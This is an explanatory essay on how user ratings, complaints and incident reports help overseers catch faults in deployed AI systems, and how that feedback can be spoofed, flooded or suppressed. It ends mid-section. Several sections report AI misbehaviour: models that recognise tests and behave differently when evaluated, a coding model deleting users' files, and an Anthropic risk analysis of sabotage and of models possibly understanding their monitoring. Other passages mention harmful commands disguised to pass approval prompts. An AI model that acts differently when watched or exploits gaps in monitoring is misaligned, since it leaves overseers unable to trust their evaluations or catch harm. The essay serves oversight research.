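# User feedback and reports as an oversight signal for deployed AI systems, and how they can be manipulated

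## What counts as user feedback, and what overseers use it for

User feedback on an AI system is information about its behaviour that comes from the people who use it. People may give it deliberately, by clicking a thumbs-down button or writing a complaint, or without meaning to, by repeating a question or abandoning a conversation. The feedback goes to the system's overseers, who are anyone with the authority to change, restrict or withdraw it, whether staff at its developer, a business that offers it to customers, or a regulator. An oversight signal is any information that overseers use to judge whether a system in public use behaves acceptably, and user feedback is one of several.

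Suppose a company sells a coding assistant, a program that uses a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to read, write and run files on a programmer's computer. The company releases an update that makes most things slightly better. But about once in every 10,000 sessions, when a user asks it to tidy up temporary files, the new version deletes the whole project folder. Nobody at the company knows this yet.

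The company is invented, but the fault is realistic. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote that the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of its model GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Usually, the model had tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the computer's shorthand for the user's home folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This mostly happened to people who had given the assistant full access and were running it without a sandbox, the barrier that confines a program to one part of the machine.

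### Ratings, implicit feedback, user reports and incident reports

A rating is a quick judgement of one answer, usually thumbs up or thumbs down. It takes one click, but few users give one. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 professional developers at Google through nine weeks of work with an in-house coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 messages and replies, or 0.6%. The researchers attribute the low rate to the interruption, since a developer in the middle of a task has little reason to stop and grade the tool.

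A rating tells an overseer that somebody liked or disliked something and, depending on the product, comes with the surrounding conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude, reports that when users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic receives the conversation up to that point and keeps it longer than ordinary chats. Users choose whether to rate, so ratings may over-represent very good and very bad answers. They can also be attached to the wrong answer. A programmer who notices ten minutes later that a folder is missing may click thumbs-down on whichever answer is then on the screen, even if it is a good answer about something else.

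Implicit feedback is what an overseer infers from users' behaviour, so giving it takes them no extra effort. For example, the programmer types "where did my files go", restores a backup, and doesn't use the assistant again until Thursday. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) divides the implicit feedback in conversations into praise and four kinds of complaint: users rephrase the request, point out that an answer was wrong, point out the error and correct it, or ask for something the answer left out.

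Developers react in their messages far more often than they leave ratings. Nam and colleagues used a language model to look for pleasure or irritation in these messages and found it in about 8% of them, nearly all irritation. The method is rough. Pasted error messages looked like anger until the researchers filtered them out. When two of the researchers checked samples by hand, they disagreed with about a quarter of the model's "neutral" verdicts. Since the model had judged about three-quarters of all messages neutral, it probably missed more reactions than it caught. Developers can also be annoyed by correct answers.

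Not every complaint describes a defect. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints from real chat logs and had a model judge which ones would apply to anyone asking the same question. The model judged that only 47.9% would. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the complaint reflects their diet rather than a flaw in the first recipe.

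A user report is a message in which a user describes a problem and expects someone to look at it. Writing one takes minutes, and the user has to know where to send it, but the overseer may learn what the user asked for, what happened, and what the user lost, which a click can't show. *Let users give feedback*, part of Google PAIR's design guide for AI products, advises acknowledging each report and explaining what will change because of it, since people who see a benefit are more likely to report again.

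Software can supply some of the technical detail that users leave out of their reports. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, has a /feedback command that offers a few labels (bug, good result, bad result, other) and a box for free text. Tibo (2025), writing for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, explains that engineers can trace a reported conversation to the hardware that processed it. A user who writes only "it deleted my folder" can therefore still give them a usable technical record.

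An incident report is a record of harm or near-harm from an AI system, which someone files with a company, a regulator or a public database. It usually takes more effort to file than other kinds of feedback, because the filer has to name the system, describe the harm and preferably provide some evidence. People outside the company can read reports in public databases, and the GPT-5.6 deletions appear in at least two of these. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that the AI investor Matt Shumer reported losing most of the files in his Mac's home folder during a clean-up task, and it includes the command reportedly responsible and OpenAI's later response.

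The other entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), belongs to a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The entry draws on press coverage, and according to its machine-written opening summary, the deletions affected users around the world. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that OpenAI spoke of a handful of cases. Both accounts can be true, but an overseer would get a very different idea of the scale depending on which one they read.

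### Training, release and investigation

Overseers use feedback to train models, to decide whether an update is fit for release, and to decide what to investigate.

Training on feedback often means preference training, which adjusts a model so that answers people rated well become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users.) The company starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers. It gives the model a prompt, scores the responses, and makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Thumbs ratings can supply the last of these. The weight the company gives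 each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

Implicit feedback, which users give without clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, can serve the same purpose. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses to its work. Collecting these responses, adjusting the model and testing the result takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

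Training would be an imprecise fix for the deleted folders. Training on a few hundred thumbs-down ratings might make the assistant less likely to delete folders, or less willing to tidy up at all, without anyone finding out what went wrong.

Before fully releasing an update, a company can run an A/B test, which gives the update to a random sample of users and compares their responses with those of a similar group on the old version. Because assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the update. OpenAI compares thumbs ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. In Cursor's test of an improved Composer, the assistant's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

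Those are averages, which a rare disaster barely changes. Suppose the invented company tests its update for a week on 5,000 people, who hold 20,000 sessions, and about two people lose a folder. If a session averages six messages and users rate 0.6% of them, as at Google, the company collects about 700 ratings, and two extra thumbs-down will not stand out. The update looks good, so the company releases it to a million users. At the same rate of use, it destroys about 400 folders a week.

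User reports can start an investigation even when a company's metrics look healthy, as happened with Codex in autumn 2025. Users complained publicly that the assistant had got worse. Tibo writes that OpenAI's own use of it and its headline figures showed no immediate sign of this, but the company still assigned some of its best engineers to the question full-time. They found several small faults but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. One bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some reports also described the model deleting and re-creating a file when an edit failed, which could cause trouble if it was interrupted between the two steps. Users had noticed real defects, but their overall diagnosis did not hold up.

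### User reports beside the other checks

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of how organisations watch AI systems after release, under the number NIST AI 800-4. For it, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and on three workshops with more than 250 participants, and sorted the work into six categories. Applied to the deleted folders, the categories come out roughly like this:

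| Category | What overseers ask | In the file-deleting case |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Repeat a fixed set of clean-up tasks after each update and count the missing files |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Check whether some servers run a different version |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Read ratings and complaints; check whether users could see what the assistant was about to delete |
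| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Look for a hidden instruction in a document the assistant had read |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Find out whether the folders held records that a customer must keep by law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Ask what happens when many firms rely on one assistant and lose work together |

Rao and colleagues place user feedback under human factors and list the overhead of collecting it as a barrier. One workshop participant expected people to ignore automated requests such as pop-up surveys, or only unhappy users to answer them. Rao and colleagues also cite research by Dai and colleagues suggesting that people may not report problems because it is too much trouble or because they do not know they can. They list how to reduce the burden on users among their open questions. These are mostly practitioners'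 opinions recorded in notes by NIST staff, but Google's 0.6% figure fits them well. The placement under human factors is a little awkward, because a user report such as "it ate my folder" could turn out to be evidence for any row of the table.

Overseers have other ways to find the fault, but each misses different things. The earliest is testing before release, when staff run the assistant on prepared tasks. These controlled conditions cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and the same model may respond differently to the same input on another day. Even with perfectly realistic tasks, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would have only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in 1,000 tests.

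Employees also use the product. OpenAI has experienced staff spend time using each new model before launch to catch problems the formal tests might miss. But the number of employees is limited, and their computers may not be set up the way customers' are. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all its staff to the same setup as outside users so that they would run into the same problems.

Automated scanning covers many more conversations. Software, often another language model, scans them in bulk and flags suspicious ones without waiting for a complaint, though this reduces users' privacy somewhat. It is less clear whether scanning detects what a user would notice. In a relevant experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model plant errors in good answers. In one of their illustrations, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts is changed so that it deletes every account.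 Other models then tried to improve the spoiled answers, with and without a comment from a simulated user. The larger model repaired 86.3% of the answers without the comment and 95.6% with it, while the smaller model repaired 42.7% without it and 77.9% with it.

The researchers then took the cases where the larger model had succeeded only with the comment and asked a strong AI judge to choose between the repaired and unrepaired answers. It picked the repaired answer 54.6% of the time. On complaints from real conversations the figure was 34%, but that result is less reliable because the automated check of which answers had been repaired agreed only weakly with human annotators there. The simulated comments were also better informed than most users' comments would be, since the model that planted each error wrote them. Still, a scanner that often cannot tell a repaired answer from an unrepaired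 one is a poor substitute for a report from a user whose accounts have vanished.

Audits bring in outsiders to examine a system or a company's procedures. Participants in the NIST workshops remarked that outside evaluations are often one-off events. A one-off audit does not cover updates made after it. Participants also asked what separates monitoring from an audit, a question the survey leaves open.

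User reports keep arriving for as long as people use the system, and almost anyone can send one. That is a strength, but it is also a weakness once the invented company relies on reports to decide whether to withdraw the update. A competitor could use fifty false names to report the loss of folders that never existed. This would be spoofed feedback, meaning ratings or reports that misstate who sent them or what happened. Ten thousand messages about a new icon, whether malicious or sincere, would be flooding, because reviewers could no longer find the few about lost work. If the report form crashes, or a support agent assumes that the programmer deleted the folder, the result is suppression, which covers anything that keeps users from making a true report or overseers from receiving or believing it.

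## What users notice that testing misses

If a fault occurs once in 10,000 sessions, the chance that *n* test sessions all miss it is 0.9999 to the power *n*. The invented coding-assistant company would therefore have to run about 30,000 sessions before release to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one deleted folder. After release, the company receives about four reports in the first week, even if only one in a hundred users who lose a folder reports it.

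That comparison favors the testers because it assumes that their sessions resemble the customers'. The GPT-5.6 deletions mostly affected people working without a sandbox, so a team that tested only in a sandbox could run a million sessions without reproducing them. Customers also have old laptops, half-finished projects and strange folder names, and they ask for things that a test team wouldn't think to type.

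Users also know what they wanted, whereas a tester has to decide in advance what counts as a good result and describe it so that a machine or a colleague can check it. A programmer who asked an AI system to tidy up a project can see without a checklist that it deleted the project. For some requests, such as a letter to an estranged brother, only the user can say whether the answer was right. Users have less of an advantage when they ask about something they don't know. Somebody who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller can tell whether the reply was clear, but probably not whether the number was correct.

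In 2021 Hong Shen, Alicia DeVos, Motahhare Eslami and Kenneth Holstein introduced the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for the way ordinary users detect, make sense of and probe a system's harmful behaviour while using it. Users can do this without knowing how the system works. In 2020, for example, Twitter users noticed that the automatic cropping of photo previews seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and they tested the idea by posting tall pictures with one face at each end. Twitter had looked for racial bias before launch and found no evidence of it. When its researchers looked again, they found a gap of about 4% in favour of white faces, and the company moved away from automatic cropping. The users were right about the direction of the bias, but their examples could not have shown its size, because people share the pictures that come out badly.

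### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts a model's behaviour in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both, and recent models often recognise tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before their release. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the post, reports that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

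A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the answer. Anthropic has also tried to measure how often models do act on it, by having a judge model score records of Anthropic's audits for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing about which way those choices went, or how far.

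In OpenAI research, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' results on a safety test, which checks whether a model respects warnings, with similar moments in anonymised Codex logs. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Remarks about being tested appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

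The researchers think the gap depends on how a model interprets the test. Models that correctly identified it as a test about warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that interpreted it as a test of resisting malicious instructions, which attackers hide in material the model reads, succeeded only 22.8% of the time. This makes sense because a model checking for planted instructions could easily mistake a genuine warning for one. However, the test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample.

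Test scores can therefore mislead in either direction, but they still help to rank models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that the models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. Measuring the actual rate of misbehaviour requires looking at real use, and user reports are only one way to do that. OpenAI also runs automated monitors over its own staff's work and replays anonymised conversations with new models. The company concedes that monitors may miss misbehaviour, that its researchers' work may not resemble other people's, and that flaws in a replay's simulated tool responses can reveal to the model that the situation is artificial. A customer's session is real, so it has no such flaws, but the customer sees only what the assistant shows and may not be looking for misbehaviour.

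### Faults that passed Anthropic's checks

Anthropic has twice published an account of faults that its users noticed and its own checks missed. The first, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), covers August and early September 2025, when three bugs in the systems that run Claude intermittently degraded its answers.

The earliest, a routing error, began on 5 August. It sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in much longer texts, and the model answered them badly there. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong group. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

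Even if every misrouted answer in early August had been worthless, Sonnet 4's average quality score would have fallen by less than 1%. The effect on the people affected was much worse because routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Among customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud service, misrouting never affected more than 0.0004% of requests. Some users had a very bad experience while others saw nothing wrong, so their reports contradicted each other.

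The other two bugs arrived in late August. One was a misconfiguration on some servers that made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or make obvious syntax errors in code. The other was subtler. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and chooses among the likelier ones, which Anthropic's software found with a fast approximate method. That method sometimes returned completely wrong candidates, but an old workaround hid the fault until engineers rewrote this part of the code and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could change depending on whether engineers had debugging tools on.

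Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups, but its evaluations missed the decline that users were describing. Anthropic thinks one reason is that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so the finished work may still pass a test. Users had been complaining since early August, but engineers found it hard to tell those complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic opened the investigation that uncovered the bugs only in late August, after the complaints had persisted and become more frequent.

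Reading the affected conversations would have helped, but Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers can do that, particularly if nobody has submitted the conversation as feedback. A user who clicked thumbs-down therefore gave engineers the broken answer itself, which they could not easily get any other way. This is a reason to value ratings even when the counts are too small to mean much.

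The reports did not identify the cause of the problems. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine server change made that day. The reports became more useful once engineers suspected a particular bug. After rolling back the faulty word-selection code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, engineers noticed complaints about Claude Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and they rolled the code back there too. They did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they never managed to reproduce the fault on that model.

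Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes, this time mostly in Claude Code itself.

In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with its reasoning effort set to "high". This setting governs how long the model works on a problem before answering. Users complained that it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests suggested that medium effort would slightly reduce quality and save a lot of time on most tasks, so on 4 March the company made medium the default. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company reversed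 its change to the default.

Both sets of complaints were reasonable. Users could see the delay, but they could not easily see what the extra thinking did for them until it stopped. Anthropic's internal tests had detected the loss of quality, but they could not measure how much users would mind it. Usage figures could not measure this either, because someone who never changes a setting may be content with it or may not know it exists. A company that acts on the loudest complaint can make its product worse, as OpenAI also found with its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025.

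The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made an edit. To make it quicker and cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour, engineers wrote code to clear the old reasoning once, but the code kept clearing it on every later turn. Claude continued working with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful, repetitive and odd in its choice of tools. The bug also made each request more expensive to process, which Anthropic believes explains a seemingly separate complaint that people were reaching their usage limits too soon.

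This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of automated tests, and daily use by Anthropic staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

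The last change came on 16 April with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's instructions that limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed the instructions line by line and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. They withdrew the line on 20 April.

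Because each change affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a broad, erratic decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems through testing or its staff's own use. It credits users who ran the /feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online with making the fixes possible.

That credit calls for some caution, because a company apologising to paying customers has good reason to thank them warmly. A broader test exposed the fault in the standing instructions, although Anthropic ran it because users were complaining. Better automated review might also have caught the reasoning bug. When engineers later ran their code-review tool on the faulty changes, it found the bug using Opus 4.7, with access to all the relevant code, but missed it using Opus 4.6. However, the engineers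 already knew these changes were bad, and Anthropic does not report how often the tool raises false alarms about harmless ones.

In both episodes, users were right that something had changed but less reliable about why. Anthropic felt the need to state in 2025 that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, though it did choose the lower default of March 2026 to make Claude Code faster. The useful reports described what had happened in enough detail for an engineer to reproduce it.

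### What an AI judge misses

Companies would need user complaints less if a strong model could read every conversation and pick out the bad answers. The most direct test of this idea so far is an experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, in which a model planted errors in good answers and other models tried to repair them. The last section gave its main results, but how far to trust them depends partly on how the experiment worked.

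The researchers took 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from a strong OpenAI model. They had another model make four flawed versions of each answer, 2,000 in all: one that swapped a cause with its effect, one that left out a crucial detail, one that gave a wrong name or number, and one that reversed a logical condition. They also added 1,000 complaints from real conversations. On the real complaints, the larger repair model fixed 70% of the problems without seeing the complaint and 89% when it saw the complaint. The smaller model fixed 26% without the complaint and 53% with it.

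They also varied how much the simulated user revealed. The larger model did best when the user explained the fix, but it still repaired 92.8% of the answers when the user only pointed out the problem and 89.7% when the user only said the answer was wrong, compared with 86.3% with no comment. A bare "that's wrong" carries about as much information as a thumbs-down, so even a rating may help a model that is trying to correct itself. The 3.4-point gain comes from only 400 answers, however, and could be partly luck. The smaller model gained about ten points from the same remark.

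The harder problem was recognising a good repair. The AI judge compared two versions of each answer, one repaired with the help of a comment and one without. For the larger model's repairs of planted errors, it preferred the version made without the comment 37.8% of the time and the version made with it 27.2% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Some of these preferences were reasonable, because both versions had often fixed the error and the one made without the comment might have improved something else. But the judge also chose badly when only the version made with the comment was right. The researchers found that comments led to more changes of substance, while models working alone focused more on tone and layout, which the judge seems to have favoured.

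To find out why, they tested whether a model is a poor judge of the errors it cannot fix by having the larger model judge the smaller model's repairs. It chose the correct repair 87.7% of the time on questions where it had been able to fix the error unaided, but only 72.2% of the time where it had needed the comment. This is awkward for a company that uses a model to check its own kind of work, since the checker is weakest where the original answer is most likely to be wrong.

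The paper's title goes too far in saying that language models "can not detect" what users tell them. The larger model repaired most planted errors without help, and 72.2% is well above chance. A judge also does better when it is much stronger than the model it judges. It picked the right repair in 80.9% of the smaller model's cases, but in little more than half of the larger model's. A developer could therefore use its best model to check a weaker one with some success, but it has nothing stronger to check the best one.

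Human annotators could not reliably compare the pairs of long, specialised answers, so nobody checked the judge's choices directly. The annotators who examined the repairs could not rule out that these had introduced new mistakes. The main results leave out creative writing, because only 59.4% of a sample of planted errors there had really spoiled the answer. The researchers did not train any model on the comments, although they expect the benefit to carry over.

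### User reports in safety arguments

Developers also rely on reports when they argue that a model is safe to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers several routes to catastrophe, including sabotage, in which an AI model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with the organisation's work or decisions in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. The analysis centres on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

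Anthropic's internal safeguards include its staff, who routinely report surprising behaviour by clicking thumbs-down or posting in internal feedback channels, especially in the first few days with a new model. An automated monitor also checks at least 10% of most employees' prompts in Claude Code, and other controls protect the model from theft. Anthropic does not claim that any one of these measures gives strong assurance, but it argues that together they would probably expose a model of this ability that attempted many actions strongly suggestive of sabotage.

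For use by customers, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond the ordinary channels through which users or researchers could choose to report something. It notes that significantly strange behaviour often reaches its staff through thumbs-down clicks, emails and social media posts, but it gives no rate. The two postmortems are weak evidence that users would report sabotage, because they concern faults that got in users' way. Somebody who used Claude Code in February could tell that it had become forgetful by April. But sabotage could be a weakness hidden in a program that otherwise works, and the user would see nothing to complain about.

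Even experts miss things in plain view. Claude Code usually asks the user to approve a command that is not on a list of permitted ones. Anthropic found this check weak, even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. This is probably because almost every command people review is harmless, so they stop paying attention. Most Anthropic staff also let Claude Code change code without asking.

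Anthropic admits that it made only a modest effort to measure how reliable human reports are, and that it is not confident staff would report every important kind of misbehaviour. It did test its automated monitor on prepared examples of sabotage. It could test people in a similar way by planting odd behaviour in an internal version of the model and counting how many employees mention it.

The gap matters more if models can tell where supervision is weak. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic later warned that models may understand how it monitors them better than its researchers believe. If so, Anthropic could be less sure that a model would not exploit the gaps.

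Someone also has to follow up the reports. Anthropic's staff weigh several factors when deciding how much effort to spend on a strange behaviour. They are more likely to assemble a well-staffed team for a major problem, and less likely to investigate a rarer failure with no clear path to catastrophe. The company had not evaluated how well these investigations would catch a model with bad intentions. It expected them to expose blatant cases, but thought they might miss subtler ones in which nobody finds conclusive evidence.

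## From a user's report to a decision inside the company

Suppose the invented company's update has deleted a programmer's project folder. Before the company withdraws the update, the programmer has to notice the loss, suspect the assistant, find out where to complain, and send a report. Software then sorts the report, somebody reads it, an engineer tries to reproduce the fault, and a person with authority over the product decides what to do. The process can fail at any of these steps, often without anyone learning that it has.

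### Choosing a channel

Programmers who find a folder missing may blame their backup software or themselves. Those who suspect the AI assistant have to decide what kind of problem to report, because companies run separate channels for different kinds.

Google's chatbot, Gemini, has good and bad response buttons under each answer. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a user who clicks one can also pick a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", write a comment and attach uploaded files. Users report general faults through a "Report a problem" form in the help menu, which accepts a screenshot, and make legal complaints through another form. They have to sign in to use the buttons or the problem form. People with school accounts, and some with work accounts, can rate answers but can't add comments.

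To file a safety report in ChatGPT, a user taps the thumbs-down button, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". A user who stops after the first tap sends only a rating, even if the problem was serious. OpenAI also has a web form for reporting content that may break its terms or the law. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, concluded from its own field research in 2025 that ChatGPT's reporting falls short of baseline expectations, according to MLex's *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*.

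Besides its thumbs buttons, Anthropic has a mailbox for safety problems, a form for security vulnerabilities, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. It asks people who report safety issues for enough detail to replicate them. This is reasonable, but a programmer whose folder has just disappeared may not know which command deleted it.

Bounties cover less than their names suggest. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a bounty for safety problems that don't count as security flaws. It accepts reports of an AI agent doing something harmful if the reporter can show plausible and material harm, so an agent deleting a programmer's folder might qualify. But few programmers would think to report it there. Most would probably click thumbs-down, so the loss of a month's work would be recorded the same way as a clumsy sentence.

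Google and OpenAI both exclude most jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its restrictions, from their public bounties. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, this is because jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, there may be infinitely many of them, and it is hard to tell when two are the same. Duplicates matter because the programme pays only the first reporter. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) directs complaints about content to the feedback buttons instead, because the buttons record the user's context and the model version.

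### What the company receives and keeps

The rules for individual users come from Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Claude Code documentation, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Channel | What the company stores | For how long | May it train on this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, thumbs up or down | The whole conversation, without raw content from connected services such as Google Drive | Up to 5 years | Yes |
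| Claude Code, /feedback | The session transcript | 5 years | Yes |
| Claude Code, session survey | Only the rating | No period given | There is no conversation to train on |
| ChatGPT, thumbs up or down | The whole conversation | No period given | Yes, even if the user has opted out of training |
| Gemini, feedback | The conversation, uploads and content from connected apps | Up to 3 years | Yes |

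Opting out of training does not cover feedback. If a ChatGPT user has opted out and then clicks thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on that whole conversation. Anthropic does not train on business customers' Claude conversations by default, but it may do so when somebody uses the feedback button. One employee can therefore make a conversation available for training even if the employer meant to keep it out. In the Playground, OpenAI's tool for developers to try out its models, the thumbs-down button appears only if the organisation has switched on a setting for it, according to OpenAI.

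A single feedback button gives careful people a reason not to report problems, because they can't allow one use of a session and refuse another. A programmer at a bank might happily let an engineer look at a broken session but not let a model learn from it. The Claude Code survey at least records the rating alone, and a second question may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the session.

The companies also differ in how much evidence they collect. Suppose an assistant misreads an email and cancels the wrong flight. Google's reviewers would receive the email along with the feedback, because Google collects what Gemini took from connected apps. Anthropic's reviewers would see the email only if the user had copied it into the chat. Anthropic also removes the user's identity before using the feedback, which protects the user but presumably makes it hard to ask them what else was running at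 the time.

A late report may leave out the conversation it is about. Gemini users can turn off a setting named Keep Activity, after which Google keeps their chats for 72 hours. If they then send feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of chats as context. A user who discovers on Monday that Gemini caused a problem on Friday may therefore send only unrelated chats.

### Sorting by software

OpenAI receives millions of support tickets a year, too many for its staff to read (OpenAI, 2025). Companies that get this many reports use automated triage, in which software sorts the reports by subject and urgency before a person investigates.

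The simplest form is classification, in which a model assigns each report to a category on a fixed list, such as "billing" or "slow answers", so that staff can see which categories are growing. Stuart Sy of OpenAI described the company's version in a 2026 talk, according to an account published by Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems. OpenAI moved its feedback from scattered spreadsheets and separate team systems into one store. It recorded where each item came from so that staff would not mistake a burst of anger on Reddit for the opinion of all users. It also had a language model extract complaints from the conversations of users who had opted into training. Sy said this gave OpenAI two to three times as much feedback it could act on.

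A fixed list of categories covers only the problems somebody has thought of. Over several releases in 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in unrelated answers. If the list has no category for goblins, a possibility Sy raised, a classifier could file a complaint about them under "style" or "irrelevant", where it would slightly raise a total without showing that the complaint was about goblins.

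OpenAI also looks for clusters of similar reports. Software converts each report into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares each recent report with its nearest neighbours and flags any group that is large and consistent enough. "It ate my repo" and "where did my files go" share almost no words, but their embeddings should be similar, so the company would see one problem with many reports instead of many unrelated tickets.

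When a company clusters reports, a loose definition of similarity merges separate faults that feel alike to users, as Anthropic's three overlapping bugs did in 2025. A strict definition, or a high minimum cluster size, leaves out rare faults, so four reports of deleted folders might never count as a cluster.

Scoring reports by severity can keep rare but serious problems from being outranked by common, minor ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 people complain about a new icon and four about lost folders. If the company weights an icon complaint at 1 and a lost folder at 500, the icon scores 900 and the folders 2,000. The ranking depends on the weights, which people have to choose. Google publishes something like a severity scale in the price list for its AI bounty. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports a top reward of $20,000 for an attack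 that alters a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and $15,000 for a similar attack on a standard one. Scoring free text with software is harder, because the software may rank a furious message about the icon above a polite one saying that "some files seem to be missing". Someone who knows that a model processes the reports can also write one that exploits the model.

If a company replaces its report classifier in May and the number of reports labeled "data loss" doubles in June, the increase may come from the new classifier rather than a worse product. Arize advises companies to keep the classifier fixed or rescore old reports with the new one, and to let the classifier abstain when its confidence is low.

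Finally, a model can summarise the reports for people who don't read them. OpenAI built an assistant that combines classifiers with GPT-5, so that a manager can ask what is driving support tickets this quarter and get a written answer within minutes. To check it, staff classified tickets by hand and data scientists wrote separate models. OpenAI says the results agreed but gives no error rate. Later, leaders compared the assistant's findings with what they were already hearing, and trusted it more when the two matched.

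That last check is weak for serious problems that managers don't already know about. If the assistant left out the deleted folders, and no manager had heard of them, its summary would still match the managers' impressions. Four tickets among 2,000 are 0.2%, too few to be among the ten most common themes. Even a summary that mentioned them might say only that "some users had problems with clean-up", which omits both how serious the harm was and the command that an engineer would need. Summaries are safer when each claim links to the original reports and the most severe reports appear in full, however few there are.

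### How many reports get through

These invented numbers show how losses multiply. A fault affects 10,000 people, 30% of them notice it, and 5% of those who notice report it. The company's forms and inboxes deliver 80% of the reports, and its software sorts 50% of the delivered ones correctly, so only 60 reports are both delivered and sorted correctly.

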